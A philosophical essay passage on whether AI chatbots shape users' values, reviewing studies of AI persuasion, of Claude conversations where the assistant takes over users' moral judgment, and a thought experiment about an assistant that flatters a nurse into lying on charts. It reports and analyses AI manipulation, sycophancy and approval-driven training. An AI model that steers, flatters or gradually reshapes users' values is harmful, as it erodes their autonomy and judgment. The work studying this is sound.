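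They also suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. Their own experiment had no human persuader, so it can't show whether a friend who discussed the same story for five minutes would have had an equally lasting effect.

### Priorities that shifted and then returned

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly, with a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each one is like them. The answers fall into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (including achievement), conservation (including security and tradition) and self-transcendence (including concern for others). Rahman and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average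 rating from their scores to see which values they put ahead of others. They then measured how far respondents favoured the first two groups, which concern personal interests, over the last two, which concern relations with others.

In September 2026 they reported an experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, wrote advice on each one, and filled in a different part of the questionnaire each time. In one dilemma, a person was choosing between a better job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the AI to help participants think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

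Participants who had talked with an AI moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests than those who had only read. Nearly all of this difference came from self-enhancement. Their raw ratings for concern for others hardly changed, so they seem to have given achievement more weight without caring less about other people. After the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups had shrunk to between -0.06 and 0.08 points and was no longer significant.

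Rahman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a person's lasting order of priorities, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgment. They compare the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass needle. One session may still be able to cause lasting change. They cite an earlier study in which a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later, though their own chatbots were not designed to do this.

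A brief shift could still matter to someone who consults a chatbot before every important decision, because it would be present each time she decided. Rahman and colleagues did not test repeated use, so they could not tell whether such shifts add up, weaken with familiarity or start afresh each time. Their participants were advising strangers, and people might respond differently to a dilemma of their own.

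The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the shift. People who talked to an AI spent nearly four minutes longer on that phase than people who read the summary, so the extra time to think may have contributed. The experiment also had no group that discussed the dilemma with a human. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the systems passed on a Western emphasis on personal achievement, since all three moved people in the same direction. That is plausible, but talking through a job offer with anyone might make ambition more prominent.

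Participants' opinions of the AI, including how much they trusted and liked it, did not predict how far their priorities moved. Their written advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But the advice did not become more alike across participants, so a researcher who looked only for uniform answers would have missed the shift.

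The people who had talked to an AI varied less than the readers in how sharply they ranked some values above others, but this difference appeared only at the third and final dilemma. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the AI group was converging on the same ranking.

### Opinions and warnings

The evidence is stronger for changes of opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues, with more than 2,500 participants in total. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. This was true even of people who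 accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

People may miss this kind of influence because they feel in control of what they write. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study of people writing with an opinionated AI, participants felt this way because they could accept or delete each suggestion. One disagreed with the AI's stance but accepted a few suggestions to see how they worked. Another did not think the AI had influenced them at all, although several participants admitted that accepting suggestions could change the direction of a text.

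An opinion about the death penalty may be closely tied to someone's values, but it can change while those values stay the same. One of the AI's suggestions was that the death penalty violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader might accept this legal claim and change sides while caring about justice and mercy as much as before.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), also from September, tested how talking to an AI changed people's beliefs about other people's values, rather than their own values. Participants rated how much people at different times valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and then talked either to a modern AI or to one that the researchers had confined to the world of 1930. Those who talked to the 1930 version lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to the modern AI lowered it only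 from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. Among those who talked to the 1930 version, the share who thought that morality had declined over the century fell from 61 to 41 per cent.

Naaman's team also tried a disclaimer like the one that tells ChatGPT's users it can make mistakes, and the AI went on shifting people's views. Other experiments on warnings have had mixed results:

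- In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, participants read arguments about four policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive.
- In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the view that most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party.
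- Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments about medical decisions. Participants were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and to pick up the AI's bias, when the researchers emphasised its risk of error more than its accuracy.

Unlike a label, a warning about bias or error gives people a reason to doubt a message. That may explain part of the difference, but not why the disclaimer about mistakes failed with the essay writers. They may have seen no mistakes to look for, since a view on the death penalty usually cannot be plainly wrong in the way a medical decision can. None of these experiments tested whether a warning protects a person's values.

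### Trials that lasted weeks

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a report from August 2026, comes closer to Omar's situation. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some of them personal topics and others impersonal topics, let the rest talk about anything, and varied whether participants used text or voice. They also gave participants scenarios and asked whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human. The researchers report that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when people did not choose to receive it.

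About 43 per cent of conversations in the personal group were mainly about emotional support, compared with about 10 per cent in the group that chose its own topics. So people can end up seeking comfort from a chatbot because somebody told them to discuss their lives with it. That resembles the start of Omar's year, but someone can prefer a chatbot's comfort on a particular evening and still care about their friends as much as ever. The design can separate the effects of topics and voices, but all nine combinations of topic and format involved ChatGPT, so no group went without a chatbot for the month.

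An earlier trial did include such a group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to Replika, a companion app, every day for 21 days while others played word games. The researchers measured loneliness, self-esteem, social health and the desire to connect with other people. Omar's desire to connect might be the first thing the chatbot affects, and the trial shows that researchers can track that desire over several weeks. They did not measure what participants valued, so if someone became less lonely and also developed quite different priorities, the surveys would record only the change in loneliness.

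### Real conversations

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers choose the topic. To see what users do unprompted, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the team work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had access to data that outsiders lack and an interest in the results.

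The researchers looked for conversations in which a user might come to make moral judgments that do not reflect the user's own values. In their example, a person knows that a local forest matters ecologically but, under subtle pressure from an AI, accepts that economic needs should come first. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers rated how far the user handed moral judgment over to Claude and called this the potential for value judgment distortion.

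One version of Claude filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as requests for help with code, and a more capable version graded the rest. In a mild case, the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on values but kept the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly treated Claude as a judge of right and wrong, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically handed over moral judgment to Claude. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since grading a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement.

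Sharma and colleagues found 7,883 moderate or severe cases. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe ones daily.

In most of these cases, Claude judged someone's character or told the user what to do, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" or declaring that the user should leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Anthropic describes the users as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude went along with it, which is very different from what happened to Sally in her sleep. The pattern usually stayed steady through a conversation, whereas encouragement of false beliefs tended to escalate.

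Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the potential had become real. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, typically by expressing regret. Someone who approves of her new values, as Beth does, would not express regret, so this method would miss her.

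In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had already made a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action. This reversal is partly a result of the method, because the signs often included regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to praise it.

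Training a chatbot on users' approval could lead to what happened in the rewarded version of Omar's story. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this possibility with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. This did not substantially change the share of answers that took over the user's judgment, so the preference model neither rewarded nor discouraged such answers much. However, choosing the best of 32 answers is a much weaker process than training a system on millions of ratings.

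Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of person who leaves ratings.

### Years, commitments and conduct

No trial had people talk to an AI for longer than 28 days, and Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations without following users from one to the next. A change that took years would also be hard to attribute to AI, because people's values shift with age, work and family, and those who avoid chatbots for a decade will probably differ in many other ways from those who use them daily. Researchers could start by asking the same people about their values every year, recording their AI use, and checking whether changes in use came before changes in values.

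There is also no good evidence that a chatbot can change a commitment central to someone's life. Teng and colleagues chose wrongdoings that pilot participants had rated as moderately immoral, so that judgments could shift in either direction. Someone who can be persuaded to take a milder view of nepotism may not change their mind about cruelty. Rahman and colleagues measured broad priorities, but did not ask whether anyone had given up a faith, a vocation or a friendship. No ethics committee would let researchers try to turn a kind person into a killer, so any evidence of changes as drastic as Sally's would have to come from ordinary use.

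There is least evidence about how people act. Rahman and colleagues had written advice from every participant but did not score which course of action it favoured, so it is unknown whether the shift towards achievement affected what people recommended. The emotional support trial asked what people would choose in imagined situations. The clearest examples of actual behaviour come from Sharma and colleagues' analysis, in which some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, a typical reaction being "it wasn't me". These users judged the messages by values they still had, so Claude had influenced their actions without changing their values.

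## Whether gradual shaping by an AI matches the philosophers' cases

In the Sally case, psychologists remake her values while she sleeps, and she wakes up surprised by what she wants. A chatbot that changed someone's values would probably do so over months of ordinary conversation. No published paper seems to apply the manipulation argument to AI systems and their users. The nearest precedent is a remark in *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical. It holds that people are not morally responsible for what others get them to do by means they cannot resist, and it cites flattery and seduction as techniques that make influence hard to resist.

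A user can resist almost any single reply from a chatbot. It is harder to say whether a long series of such replies can excuse her. Philosophers did not devise their theories for this question, but their conditions are precise enough to apply to a hypothetical user.

### A nurse's eighty weeks

Joan is a hospital nurse. As a student she saw a colleague hide a mistake that hurt a patient, and since then she has made a point of telling patients the truth. For years she has not been tempted to alter a record. Then she starts talking to an AI assistant after every shift, partly for help with paperwork and partly for company. Eighteen months later, on a busy night, she gives a man his antibiotic three hours late. She writes on his chart that she gave it on time, and when he asks, she tells him that he hasn't missed anything. She has thought about it. Admitting the delay would mean half an hour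 of forms, and she now thinks that saving herself the trouble is reason enough to lie.

Nobody has measured a change like this, so the numbers here are invented. The scale for Joan's view of honesty towards patients runs from 1 (a nurse may lie to a patient for convenience whenever she likes) to 9 (she must never do so). Joan starts at 8 and drops by 0.05 points a week.

| Week | Joan's view | Change that week | Change since the start |
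|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | none | none |
| 1 | 7.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 7.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 6.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 80 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

If a bad shift at work can move her answer by half a point from one day to the next, the weekly drift is a tenth of that normal variation, too small for her to feel. If a colleague asked her every week to answer with a whole number, her answer would change only four times, around weeks 10, 30, 50 and 70.

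The steps add up only if they all go the same way and none of them fades. Experiments have not shown this. The shift towards personal achievement that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, and nobody has tested what eighty weeks of such conversations would do.

### Four histories with the same result

The drift in Joan's values could have been deliberate. The assistant's operator might sell it to hospitals that want fewer complaints, and might have trained it to make nurses more relaxed about withholding information from patients.

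Training could have rewarded the change. In that case, the operator only wanted nurses to keep using the assistant. Replies that made nurses slightly more comfortable with small lies also made them more likely to come back, so training made those replies more common, and nobody noticed.

In the by-product version, the developers scored the assistant only on accuracy. It drafts the explanations to patients that Joan used to write. She no longer has to decide what each patient should know, and she gradually stops caring much about it.

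A fourth possibility is that good arguments persuaded Joan. She asked the assistant whether strict honesty is always right, and it gave her strong reasons on both sides. The reasons against were that a frightened patient may refuse a treatment he needs, and that explaining a trivial delay takes time from someone sicker. She tried these arguments out on her colleagues, compared them with what she had seen on the ward, and gradually changed her mind. They are real reasons, even if they do not justify a false entry on a chart.

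### What each theory implies for Joan

On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter which of these histories is true. Mele quotes a passage from 2002 in which Frankfurt adds one requirement, that a person's desires fit reasonably well with the rest of her psychology. A slow change meets this requirement more easily than a sudden one. By week 80 Joan has had time to adjust her other attitudes, and she thinks of her more candid colleagues as fussy. But Frankfurt describes someone with no reservations, and Joan probably had some at week 50, when her view stood at 5.5. So on his view she is most clearly to blame once the shaping is complete, which some people will see as a reason to doubt the view.

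Joan does not meet Mele's condition for being excused, which requires that very recent manipulation suddenly and radically transformed her values. Last week's change of 0.05 points was recent but not radical. The change over eighty weeks was radical, but it was not sudden, and most of it was not recent. This does not settle whether she is responsible.

Speed probably does not matter in itself. If the psychologists had visited Sally every night for eighty weeks and moved her values slightly closer to Chuck's each time, she would not meet the condition either. Yet she would have had no more say in the nightly changes than the original Sally had in the single one. Mele's reasons for denying the little boy Mike credit for his implanted kindness also do not depend on speed. At least two of them, the distance between the old and new values and the fact that the act would not otherwise have happened,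 could apply to Joan in the chosen version, although "implanted" is a strong word for what happens in a conversation.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is easier for Joan to meet. She has long seen herself as someone whom patients can fairly thank or resent, she learned this from how patients treated her, and she still decides what to do by thinking it through. It is less clear whether she meets Fischer's further requirement that people have a fair opportunity to filter new attitudes through their own character. She clearly had that opportunity if good arguments persuaded her. In the other versions, the answer depends on whether an opportunity is fair when she had no reason to think she needed it.

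The closest case to Joan's is De Marco's Plum, whom a manipulator influences slightly throughout his life. A bypassing theorist has to treat this Plum like one who gets the same influences from a machine that nobody controls. On this approach, Joan's chosen and by-product changes should get the same verdict, and she is plausibly responsible if each influence was easy to resist. De Marco also mentions Kaiserman's ground for reducing blame, which even hard-liners could accept. If the influences gave Plum no reasons but still helped to cause what he did, they may have made him less sensitive to reasons in general. That would reduce Joan's blame more if the assistant soothed and flattered her than if it gave her arguments.

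Yaffe's account may be the closest fit. De Marco and Cyr observe that he is mainly concerned with manipulators who have roughly normal human powers and with processes that take a long time. His test is whether something would have put Joan back on course if she had strayed. Suppose that in week 30, when her view stands at 6.5, a patient's daughter thanks her warmly for admitting a mistake, and her view rises to 7.5. In the by-product version, nothing counteracts the rise. If the drift resumes at its old pace, her view is at 5 in week 80, and she may well fill in the chart truthfully.

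In the chosen version, the assistant adapts to the change in how she talks by dwelling more on how tired she is and praising her practical sense. To reach 4 on schedule, she has to lose 3.5 points in the remaining 50 weeks, or 0.07 a week, which is still far too little to notice. Fewer lives are available to this Joan, and Yaffe would call her less free. The same is true in the rewarded version if the system keeps adapting to whatever brings her back, because tracking does not require an intention. But if the system keeps no memory of her and responds to every nurse the same way, it may push her in one direction without correcting her when she strays, which makes her more like the boy whose confinement was an accident.

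On this account, an assistant that gives her only sound arguments still tracks her if it would have kept finding new ones until she agreed, but not if it would have accepted whatever she concluded.

On Waller's view, Joan is less to blame only if another agent effectively intended what she did. An operator who wanted nurses to falsify charts would meet that condition. One who only wanted them to be more relaxed might not have intended what she wrote.

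| View | Chosen change | Rewarded change | By-product change | Good arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Mele | Condition not met, question open | The same | The same | Condition not met, and no clear ground for an excuse |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible if she had a fair chance to examine the change | The same | The same | Responsible |
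| De Marco's graded bypassing | Responsible, perhaps with reduced blame | The same | The same | Responsible |
| Yaffe | Less responsible | Less responsible if the system keeps correcting her | Responsible | Responsible, unless the assistant would have argued until she agreed |
| Waller | Less to blame if the operator intended false records | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Pereboom | Not responsible if determinism is true | The same | The same | The same |

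Frankfurt and Pereboom disagree about Joan's guilt, but neither thinks it depends on her history with the assistant. Only Yaffe's and Waller's views distinguish the chosen change from the by-product.

### Whether slowness gives her time or hides the change

Sally had a few hours between waking up and killing George, whereas Joan had eighty weeks, or 320 shifts. For most of that time, Joan still had most of her old commitment to honesty and could have used it to judge what was happening to her. De Marco holds that a chance to shed new attitudes, resist them or integrate them with older values can restore responsibility even after a radical reversal, and Joan seems to have had that chance throughout.

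Joan may also have caused some of the change herself. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, particularly when they had been unsure beforehand. Around week 60, when Joan was unsure, she might have told a patient that the doctor was on his way when she knew he wasn't. If that made the next lie easier, the assistant didn't cause all four points of the change.

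People ordinarily go wrong gradually too. An accountant who begins by borrowing twenty pounds from a client and ends by emptying the account had years in which to stop, and we usually count that against him. If changing by small steps were enough to excuse someone, it would excuse him too.

However, time to reflect helps only someone who knows there is something to reflect on. Sally's new desire surprised her, and that surprise could have led her to tell a friend or see a doctor. Joan changed too gradually to be surprised, so although she had 320 shifts in which to reflect, she lacked the most obvious reason to do so.

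Joan's standard for judging the change was also moving. At week 0 she would have been appalled to learn that she would one day hold a view of 4.95. At week 60 her own view is 5, and 4.95 seems no different from what she already thinks. She could reflect honestly every week and approve every step. Sally's approval of her new values came entirely from the psychologists' work, whereas Joan's comes partly from the assistant's, and more so each week. Sharma and colleagues think repeated small distortions of judgment can compound until a person is living in circumstances that do not reflect her own values, perhaps without realising it, as people can lose themselves for decades in a relationship.

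The two sides are talking about different things. Slow change gives a person time, but a fair opportunity also requires something unchanged to compare herself with, such as a diary, an old friend or a written rule. Joan had several such things. Her colleagues still held the view she had started with, and she had to sign the chart for a time she knew was wrong. She could still recognise that the patient would have a fair complaint. That seems enough to hold her responsible for the false entry, though perhaps somewhat less than a nurse who had never cared about honesty and never tried to. Blame is harder to justify if the assistant had been telling her for months that her colleagues were self-righteous, because that would have weakened a comparison that could have helped her. Omar, who stopped caring about his friends, is in a worse position than Joan because he had stopped seeing the people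 most likely to point out the change.

### Pereboom's third case

Slow shaping by an AI is most like the third of Pereboom's four cases, in which Plum's upbringing makes him selfish. Two differences are reasons to hold Joan more responsible than Plum. Plum was a small child when his training began, while Joan was an adult who could have closed the application at any time. Joan also had an earlier outlook from which to criticise the shaping, which Plum lacked.

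But the assistant wore away good values that Joan had worked for, whereas Plum's upbringing gave him bad ones from the start. Sally's story is so disturbing because she too loses good values she had worked for.

An incompatibilist gains little by replacing Plum with Joan. Most people's values drift under influences that they don't notice and that nobody planned, so it is easy to accept the no-difference premise, that nothing relevant separates Joan in the by-product version from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. But the same resemblance makes it hard to accept that she is innocent. By contrast, readers readily accept that Sally is innocent and resist comparing her to ordinary people. The closer a story comes to everyday life, the less the argument can rely on our reaction to the victim and the more it has to rely on that premise.

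### People who grow up with an assistant

Tom has talked to an assistant every day since he was four. At nineteen he is a trainee nurse, and he falsifies a chart for the same reason as Joan. He has never believed that patients are always owed the truth, so the assistant has not changed his mind.

Most of what might excuse Joan is therefore irrelevant to Tom. He had no long-standing values for the assistant to transform, so Mele's condition does not apply. A bypassing theorist cannot say that his judgment was overridden, because he had not yet developed any. He is closer to Ernie and Bernie. If the operator planned what sort of adult he would become, he resembles Ernie, although no operator has Diana's foresight. If nobody planned it, he resembles Bernie, and his blameworthiness is no more in doubt than that of someone whose parents taught him badly.

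Mele suggests that a person who has no responsibility for any part of the state of mind behind an act may not be fully responsible for the act. That would reduce Tom's blame for the first things he did as a small child, as it would any child's, but by nineteen he has been making his own choices for years. Mele also describes a theory by Haji that divides moral development into a childhood stage and a later stage at which people have become free agents. Under such a theory, we could apply different standards to how Tom got his values at six and how he revised them at sixteen.

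On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person fully owns the process that leads to his acts only if he sees himself as someone whom others can fairly resent. A child whose main companion was an assistant that stayed pleasant whatever he said might reach adulthood without seeing himself that way, because the assistant would give him no evidence for it. This is a reason to worry about children who spend little time with other people, because a child with brothers, teachers and a football team will get plenty of evidence from them.

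Sharma and colleagues point out that children appropriately defer to their parents, and that deference does harm only when it distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Tom's case would be much more serious if the assistant corrected him whenever he began to think for himself. He would then resemble Yaffe's prisoner, though he could still go to school.

### Parents, advertisers and cults

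People shape one another's values constantly, and much of this is welcome. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desire back to Aristotle, and note that modern institutions deliberately encourage tolerance and discourage smoking. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. A nurse who was once too rigid might be glad that an AI assistant helped her become more humane.

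We could not tell from Joan's ratings alone which kind of change she went through, because they could be the same whether the assistant flattered or persuaded her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar problem for developers who train AI on people's moral judgments. If those judgments shift over time, the developers need to know what caused the shift before they can decide whether to follow it.

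*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists requirements that should become stricter as a system's power over people's preferences grows. People should know about the influence, endorse the change on reflection, and be able to contest and reverse it. Their well-being should also be measured in ways that do not depend on the preferences the system has shaped. The paper proposes these as conditions for treating someone's choices as evidence of what is good for them, not as a test of blame, but they are useful for comparing kinds of influence.

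Endorsement is the hardest of these to apply. Kanwal and Tran give a formal version in which the person judges the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end. Joan's change passes that test, since she is content with it at week 80, and so does Sally's. Judging by the preferences the person had at the start would rule out Joan's change, but also many religious conversions and some of the ways parenthood changes people. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. Joan's change would then fail early in the period and pass later, so we would still have to decide which of her views counts for more.

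They also propose limits on how fast and how far a system may shift someone's preferences. A limit on speed alone would not help Joan, since an assistant allowed to move her by 0.1 points a week could take her from 8 to 4 in 40 weeks. A limit on the total, say one point, would stop the drift in week 20. Kanwal and Tran measure change against a baseline of how the person would have developed otherwise. If long hours would have brought Joan down to 7 without any assistant, the assistant accounts for three of the four points she lost. They add up the gap for every week, so the total reflects both how far she is from the baseline and how long she has been away from it. With a baseline that stays at 8, the total reaches 162 by week 80 (0.05 for the first week, 0.10 for the second, and so on up to 4). To compute it, a developer would need to know how Joan would have developed without the assistant,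 and nobody knows that.

Another of their limits is easier to apply. A system should not increase a person's factual errors about matters that affect what she values. If the assistant told Joan that late antibiotics never do harm, she would have the ordinary excuse of being misinformed for part of what she did, whatever we think about manipulation.

Good parents do reasonably well by these standards. They influence a child before he can agree to it, but they do so mostly in the open, they have to put up with his arguments, and they generally want him to be able to disagree with them one day. But they are a problem for Yaffe, because a mother who notices that her son has started lying and takes steps to stop it is tracking a pattern of response, just as the jailer is. Yaffe could answer that she is teaching her son to respond to more reasons, while the jailer is training his prisoner to respond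 to fewer. On that view, the direction of the correction matters at least as much as whether correction occurs, and Joan's assistant is objectionable because it made her less responsive to what patients are owed.

Advertisers usually have a narrower aim, which is to get us to choose one product or candidate. De Marco likens everyday marketing to weak manipulation and notes that researchers dispute how well nudges work, although at least one study that survives the criticism found that some do. Advertisements also compete with one another, and people usually recognise them. Joan's assistant speaks to her alone, has no competitor in the conversation and, in some versions, remembers what she has told it.

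Cults aim at a change as large as Joan's and often larger. They commonly separate members from family and friends, who could show them how much they have changed. Joan kept her colleagues, so she is better off than a cult member in the respect that matters most for reflection. She is worse off in another respect, because someone who joins a cult generally knows that he has joined something and that it is asking him to change.

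Illegitimate influence does not always excuse the person it affects. A teenager whom a shoe company has manipulated into envy is still to blame for stealing a classmate's trainers. Some cult members who commit crimes seem to deserve less blame than others would, but few people would excuse all of them completely. The criteria for legitimate change mainly help us judge the influence. A failure to meet them affects Joan's blame only where it also took away her chance to notice and resist. A hidden aim might not have taken away that chance, since she could have rejected the assistant's excuses without knowing why it offered them. An assistant that steered her away from everyone who still held her old view would have reduced that chance far more.

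## Who is responsible for what the person then does

Suppose Joan's patient discovers the false entry and learns that an AI assistant spent eighteen months wearing down her honesty. He may think that any blame Joan loses must pass to the company that runs the assistant. Or he may think the company is blameless, because Joan is an adult who wrote the entry herself. Both thoughts assume that there is a fixed amount of blame for a lie on a chart, so one party can have more only if the other has less.

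### Whether blame comes in a fixed amount

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this assumption the pie fallacy. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If blame were divided like a pie, each assassin would get half as much as a lone gunman. But each has done everything a lone gunman does, and the fact that a stranger fired at the same time can hardly halve his guilt.

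A second person's involvement sometimes reduces the first person's responsibility. If two assassins shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill him, Kaiserman thinks each assassin is less responsible for the death, because his shot was only part of what caused it. The same would be true of the first assassin if the second gun had gone off by itself. He is less responsible because his own shot contributed less, whether or not anyone is to blame for the other bullet.

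Kaiserman treats manipulation in the same way. A hypnotist who wants someone dead might make a man divert a runaway trolley towards the victim. The man is not responsible, because he was not responding to any reason when he diverted the trolley. That is a fact about him, even though the hypnotist caused it. If the hypnosis was too weak to work alone, and the man also saw that diverting the trolley would save ten people, he is partly responsible. The more the hypnosis contributed to his action, the less he was responding to reasons. So the man's responsibility can fall as the hypnotist's rises, without any responsibility being transferred between them.

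De Marco and Cyr also deny that manipulator-focused theorists have to believe in a transfer of responsibility, citing arguments against the idea by Kaiserman and by Carolina Sartorio. They point out that philosophers sometimes describe a manipulator who does not meet the usual conditions for responsibility. If Diana were too deranged to be responsible for anything, nobody could explain Ernie's innocence by saying she had taken over his guilt. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, likewise holds that one person can be partly responsible for a wrong while another is wholly responsible.

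If they are right, Joan and the company may both deserve full blame for the false entry. Perhaps neither does. Someone who excuses Natalie, whose values changed in an electrical storm, has nobody else to blame for the killing.

Compensation has to add up to what the victim lost, so a court might order the company to pay most of the patient's damages and Joan to pay the rest. These shares would not measure what either of them deserves, since a company can be liable for a defective product even if its staff took every reasonable care.

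### What each view implies for everyone else

If Pereboom's argument succeeds and the world is deterministic, nobody at the company deserves blame either. An executive who ordered engineers to make nurses less honest is in the same position as Joan, because factors beyond his control also produced his decision. Pereboom still thinks we can protest against wrongdoing, protect people from it and try to repair the damage. Joan would owe her patient the truth, and the hospital would have a reason to stop using the assistant. Someone with this view might put more pressure on the company than on Joan, since a change to one product could protect patients on hundreds of wards.

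Hard-line compatibilists hold that Joan is as blameworthy as she would be if no one had shaped her values. For Talbert, what matters is that she gave her own convenience more weight than the patient's claim to the truth, whoever taught her to. If the company's staff knowingly made her like that, they have still wronged her, and they may also be to blame for what she did to the patient.

The shaping changes what Joan deserves only on a soft-line view, and soft-line views differ on whether her excuse requires a controller. If she has an excuse because something bypassed her judgment, no one need have caused the bypassing. An excuse based on control by something else does require a controller, but not a guilty one. Yaffe's robotic tutor, for example, could make a pupil less free without being able to form an intention.

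### Whether an AI can deserve blame

Nobody at the company wrote the replies that Joan read, so her patient might blame the assistant itself. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, lists five conditions that he thinks are together enough to make someone responsible for an act:

1. She has direct control over it.
2. She is aware of what she is doing.
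3. She is aware of its moral significance.
4. She can feel and understand moral emotions and attitudes such as guilt, gratitude and indignation.
5. She did not get the desires or values behind it through manipulation that bypassed her reasoning, and they are her own.

An assistant that tells Joan not to worry about small delays might meet the first three conditions in some sense. The fourth is more doubtful, because writing convincingly about guilt doesn't show whether a system feels any. Blomberg claims only that the conditions are enough for responsibility, so a system that failed one might still be responsible, but anyone who blamed it would need another account of why it was responsible.

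The fifth condition makes it hard to blame the assistant and excuse Joan on the same theory. Joan had decades of her own experience before the assistant began to influence her, whereas the assistant got all its values from training. If having engineered values excuses Joan, it seems to excuse the assistant even more clearly. A structuralist can ignore the origin of the assistant's values, but only by ignoring the origin of Joan's too.

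Someone who follows Fischer could treat the two cases differently. Fischer blames Ernie and excuses Sally, and the assistant is in one respect more like Ernie, because it had no earlier values for its developers to override. But developers often retrain a system after its release, and an assistant that had been scrupulously honest until an update would be more like Sally.

Developers can correct the assistant whether or not it deserves blame. If its values came from them, they are the natural next candidates for blame, but excusing the assistant does not make them blameworthy. They may have taken every reasonable precaution and still produced a system that wore down Joan's honesty.

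### What the company could have foreseen

Blomberg argues that a person can be fully to blame for someone else's free act. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will then kill Mouzone, which Omar does. Blomberg compares this with a case where Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same chance of killing him. He thinks Stringer is equally to blame in both cases, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the first.

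Deery and Nahmias would object that the causal connection is fragile when it runs through a free person such as Omar, who might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg answers that foresight and intention matter more than how robust the connection is. A murderer who kills with an elaborate contraption is no less guilty because it could have failed at any point.

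If the assistant's operator wanted nurses to falsify charts, it would therefore be fully to blame for Joan's entry. More realistically, the operator only wanted a popular product. Blomberg thinks a person can also be responsible for another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence, though less than fully to blame. In an example he cites from Holly Smith, a doctor doesn't tell a colleague that a standard treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and a baby suffers. The doctor didn't intend the harm, but he should have passed on what he knew.

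Voinea, Register and colleagues apply a similar standard to chatbots in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). They hold that people have a duty to avoid contributing to harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. Goethe could not alter *The Sorrows of Young Werther* after publication, although people linked the novel to suicides among young men. The makers of an online game can monitor players and change the rules. A chatbot company has less control over the content than a novelist or game maker because each user steers the conversation, but it can monitor individual conversations and update the system when it finds a problem. When the company behind Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it reduced their capacity for erotic role play.

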